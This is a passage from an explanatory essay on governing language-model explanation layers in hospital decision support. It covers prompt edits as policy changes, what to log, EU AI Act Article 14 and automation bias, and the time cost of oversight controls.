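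Reviewing 200 cases a year at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours. That is enough to notice a common problem but not a rare one. If narratives lead to a wrong decision in one case in 200, the chance that the whole sample contains none is:

0.995²⁰⁰ = 37%

The hospital can improve its chances by also reviewing cases with a high score but a reassuring narrative, since software can find those automatically.

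### Why a prompt edit is a policy change

Suppose the hospital's policy is to treat suspected infections when the risk reaches about 20%. Doctors complain that the language model's explanations are alarmist, so an engineer adds "use calm language" to its prompt. The predictive model and the written policy stay the same, but doctors now treat fewer patients at every score.

| Score | Doctors who treat, old prompt | Doctors who treat, new prompt |
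|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.30 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 95% | 80% |

The effective threshold, the score at which half of the doctors treat, has risen from 0.20 to 0.30. If 1,000 patients a year had each of these scores, the edit would reduce the number treated from 2,350 to 1,600. A clinical committee would expect a written change of that size to need its approval, so the prompt edit should need it too. In a bank, whoever approves lending policy would have the same duty, especially since federal model-risk guidance excludes generative models.

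It is hard to tell in advance which prompt edits are harmless. Chappidi and colleagues cite research in which changes to a prompt's pronouns or syntax meaningfully altered a model's output. A supplier's update to the model can also alter the output, even if the prompt stays the same. The deployer should therefore use a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, and agree with the supplier on advance notice of any change to the model.

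In one workable procedure, the hospital stores a set of old cases, and software runs the old and new versions on each case several times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The software then lists changes in recommendations, risk words and omitted results. If the differences are no larger than the old version's normal variation, one responsible person can approve the edit. Otherwise, the hospital runs a swap test with the old narrative as text A and the new one as text B, and the committee decides whether it wants the new pattern of treatment. The hospital also keeps the old version in case it has to switch back.

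### What to log

To reconstruct a case, an investigator needs the whole chain as it was when the person decided:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Score, and version of the predictive model | Checking whether the score was sound |
| Attributions | Checking whether the narrative reported them correctly |
| Complete prompt, including the patient's data | Seeing what the language model received and what the builders left out |
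| Language-model version and settings | Linking a fault to an update |
| Retrieved documents, with their versions | Checking whether a guideline was current |
| Narrative exactly as displayed, and any rejected drafts | Seeing what the doctor could read |
| Human action: first answer, records opened, final decision, reason and times | Estimating how much the text influenced her |

The system has to save the narrative, because running the same prompt again may produce a different one. It should also record what was on the screen. In a comment on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a 2026 post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, Royce Priem argues that unless the system captures in the moment what a clinician saw and whether she could intervene, no later documentation can recover that information.

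Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that experts could examine time stamps for signs of inattention. A 200-word narrative takes about 50 seconds to read, so a doctor who approves it after four seconds has probably not read it. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that proving automation bias usually takes many data points, so one decision is rarely enough. These logs also contain sensitive information about patients and staff. If managers use the times to discipline slow doctors, they will encourage the quick approvals that the logs are meant to detect.

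European standards on logging are still unfinished. The draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, has clauses on logging events that may indicate a substantial modification and events that help deployers monitor a system. ISO/IEC's *AI system logging* (2025), a related international draft, is planned for publication in June 2027.

### What Article 14 requires

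*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. The article requires an independent check by two people only for certain biometric identification systems.

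An explanation layer may help meet one of these requirements and hinder another. A provider could offer the explanation as a tool for interpreting the score, but if fluent prose makes doctors accept wrong scores, the explanation also increases automation bias. Article 14 doesn't specify how to weigh the benefit against the harm, but a swap test would at least provide evidence.

Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the law for requiring awareness of the bias rather than its reduction. A provider might put "AI can make mistakes" on the screen and consider the duty met. They also think the duty is misplaced, because it falls on the provider while the deployer controls workload and training. They argue that deployers share the duty because they must assign competent and supported staff, and that oversight has to be effective in practice. They worry about overcorrection too, because people who distrust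 every output will reject correct ones, which harms the deployer and the people affected.

Regulators could use a checklist or an experiment to test compliance with oversight requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of possible checklist items, such as whether staff know that they tend to overtrust AI. A checklist costs little to run, but a hospital could satisfy every item even if its doctors approved every narrative. An experiment would measure whether staff detect and override wrong outputs, but it needs specialists, and its results may not hold at another hospital or after a system update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer. A checklist alone seems too weak for explanation layers, because the problem is how people respond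 to the text.

A draft European standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), may move in that direction. Published by DIN, Germany's standards body, it is the third part of the series that includes the logging draft. Its table of contents lists separate clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for that bias, overload, retrospective review and overriding outputs. The public consultation ended on 7 October 2026, according to DIN, but the requirements could still change.

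Official guidance also does not treat a human reviewer as sufficient. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that the guidelines are not binding, and the high-risk duties have not yet begun. TechDispatch, a series from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists the belief that automation does not influence human judgement among common wrong assumptions about oversight. Meeting Article 14 also does not guarantee that a decision counts as human under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that after *SCHUFA* a decision can still legally count as automated even if the person who signed it was fully aware of automation bias.

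### Do the controls cancel the time saved?

Builders add narratives partly to save time, and a critic could object that first answers, blind reviews and swap tests use up all the time saved. Suppose the narrative saves a doctor two minutes per patient in a hospital with 10,000 patients a year. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, although the difference was not significant, and the veterinary radiologists took no longer. Two hundred blind reviews add 12 seconds per patient, and a yearly swap test with 800 decisions of five minutes each adds 24 seconds. If answering first does take 57 seconds, the three checks together use 93 of the 120 seconds saved.

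time left = 120 − 57 − 12 − 24 = 27 seconds per patient

The objection is therefore largely right about a hospital that applies every control to every patient. But most of the extra time comes from the first answers, and the hospital can limit those to the most serious decisions. If it required them for a fifth of patients, it would keep about 73 of the 120 seconds. A swap test also costs less per case as the number of cases grows, and small hospitals that use the same product could share one. Logging, displaying the score first and automatic checks take almost none of the doctor's time.

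Some of the two minutes may not be a real saving. The hospital has gained time if the narrative helps doctors work faster by showing them the right results, but if they are faster because they no longer open the record, they are checking less, and the hospital needs to know how many errors result. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A link from the word "lactate" to the dated result would make checking quicker, and could reduce both doctors' workload and their dependence on the text.

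A security centre with thousands of waiting alerts can't review them all, but it can still test a sample. If a deployer finds that the explanation layer saves time only when nobody checks its effect on decisions, it should go back to showing the score and the evidence.
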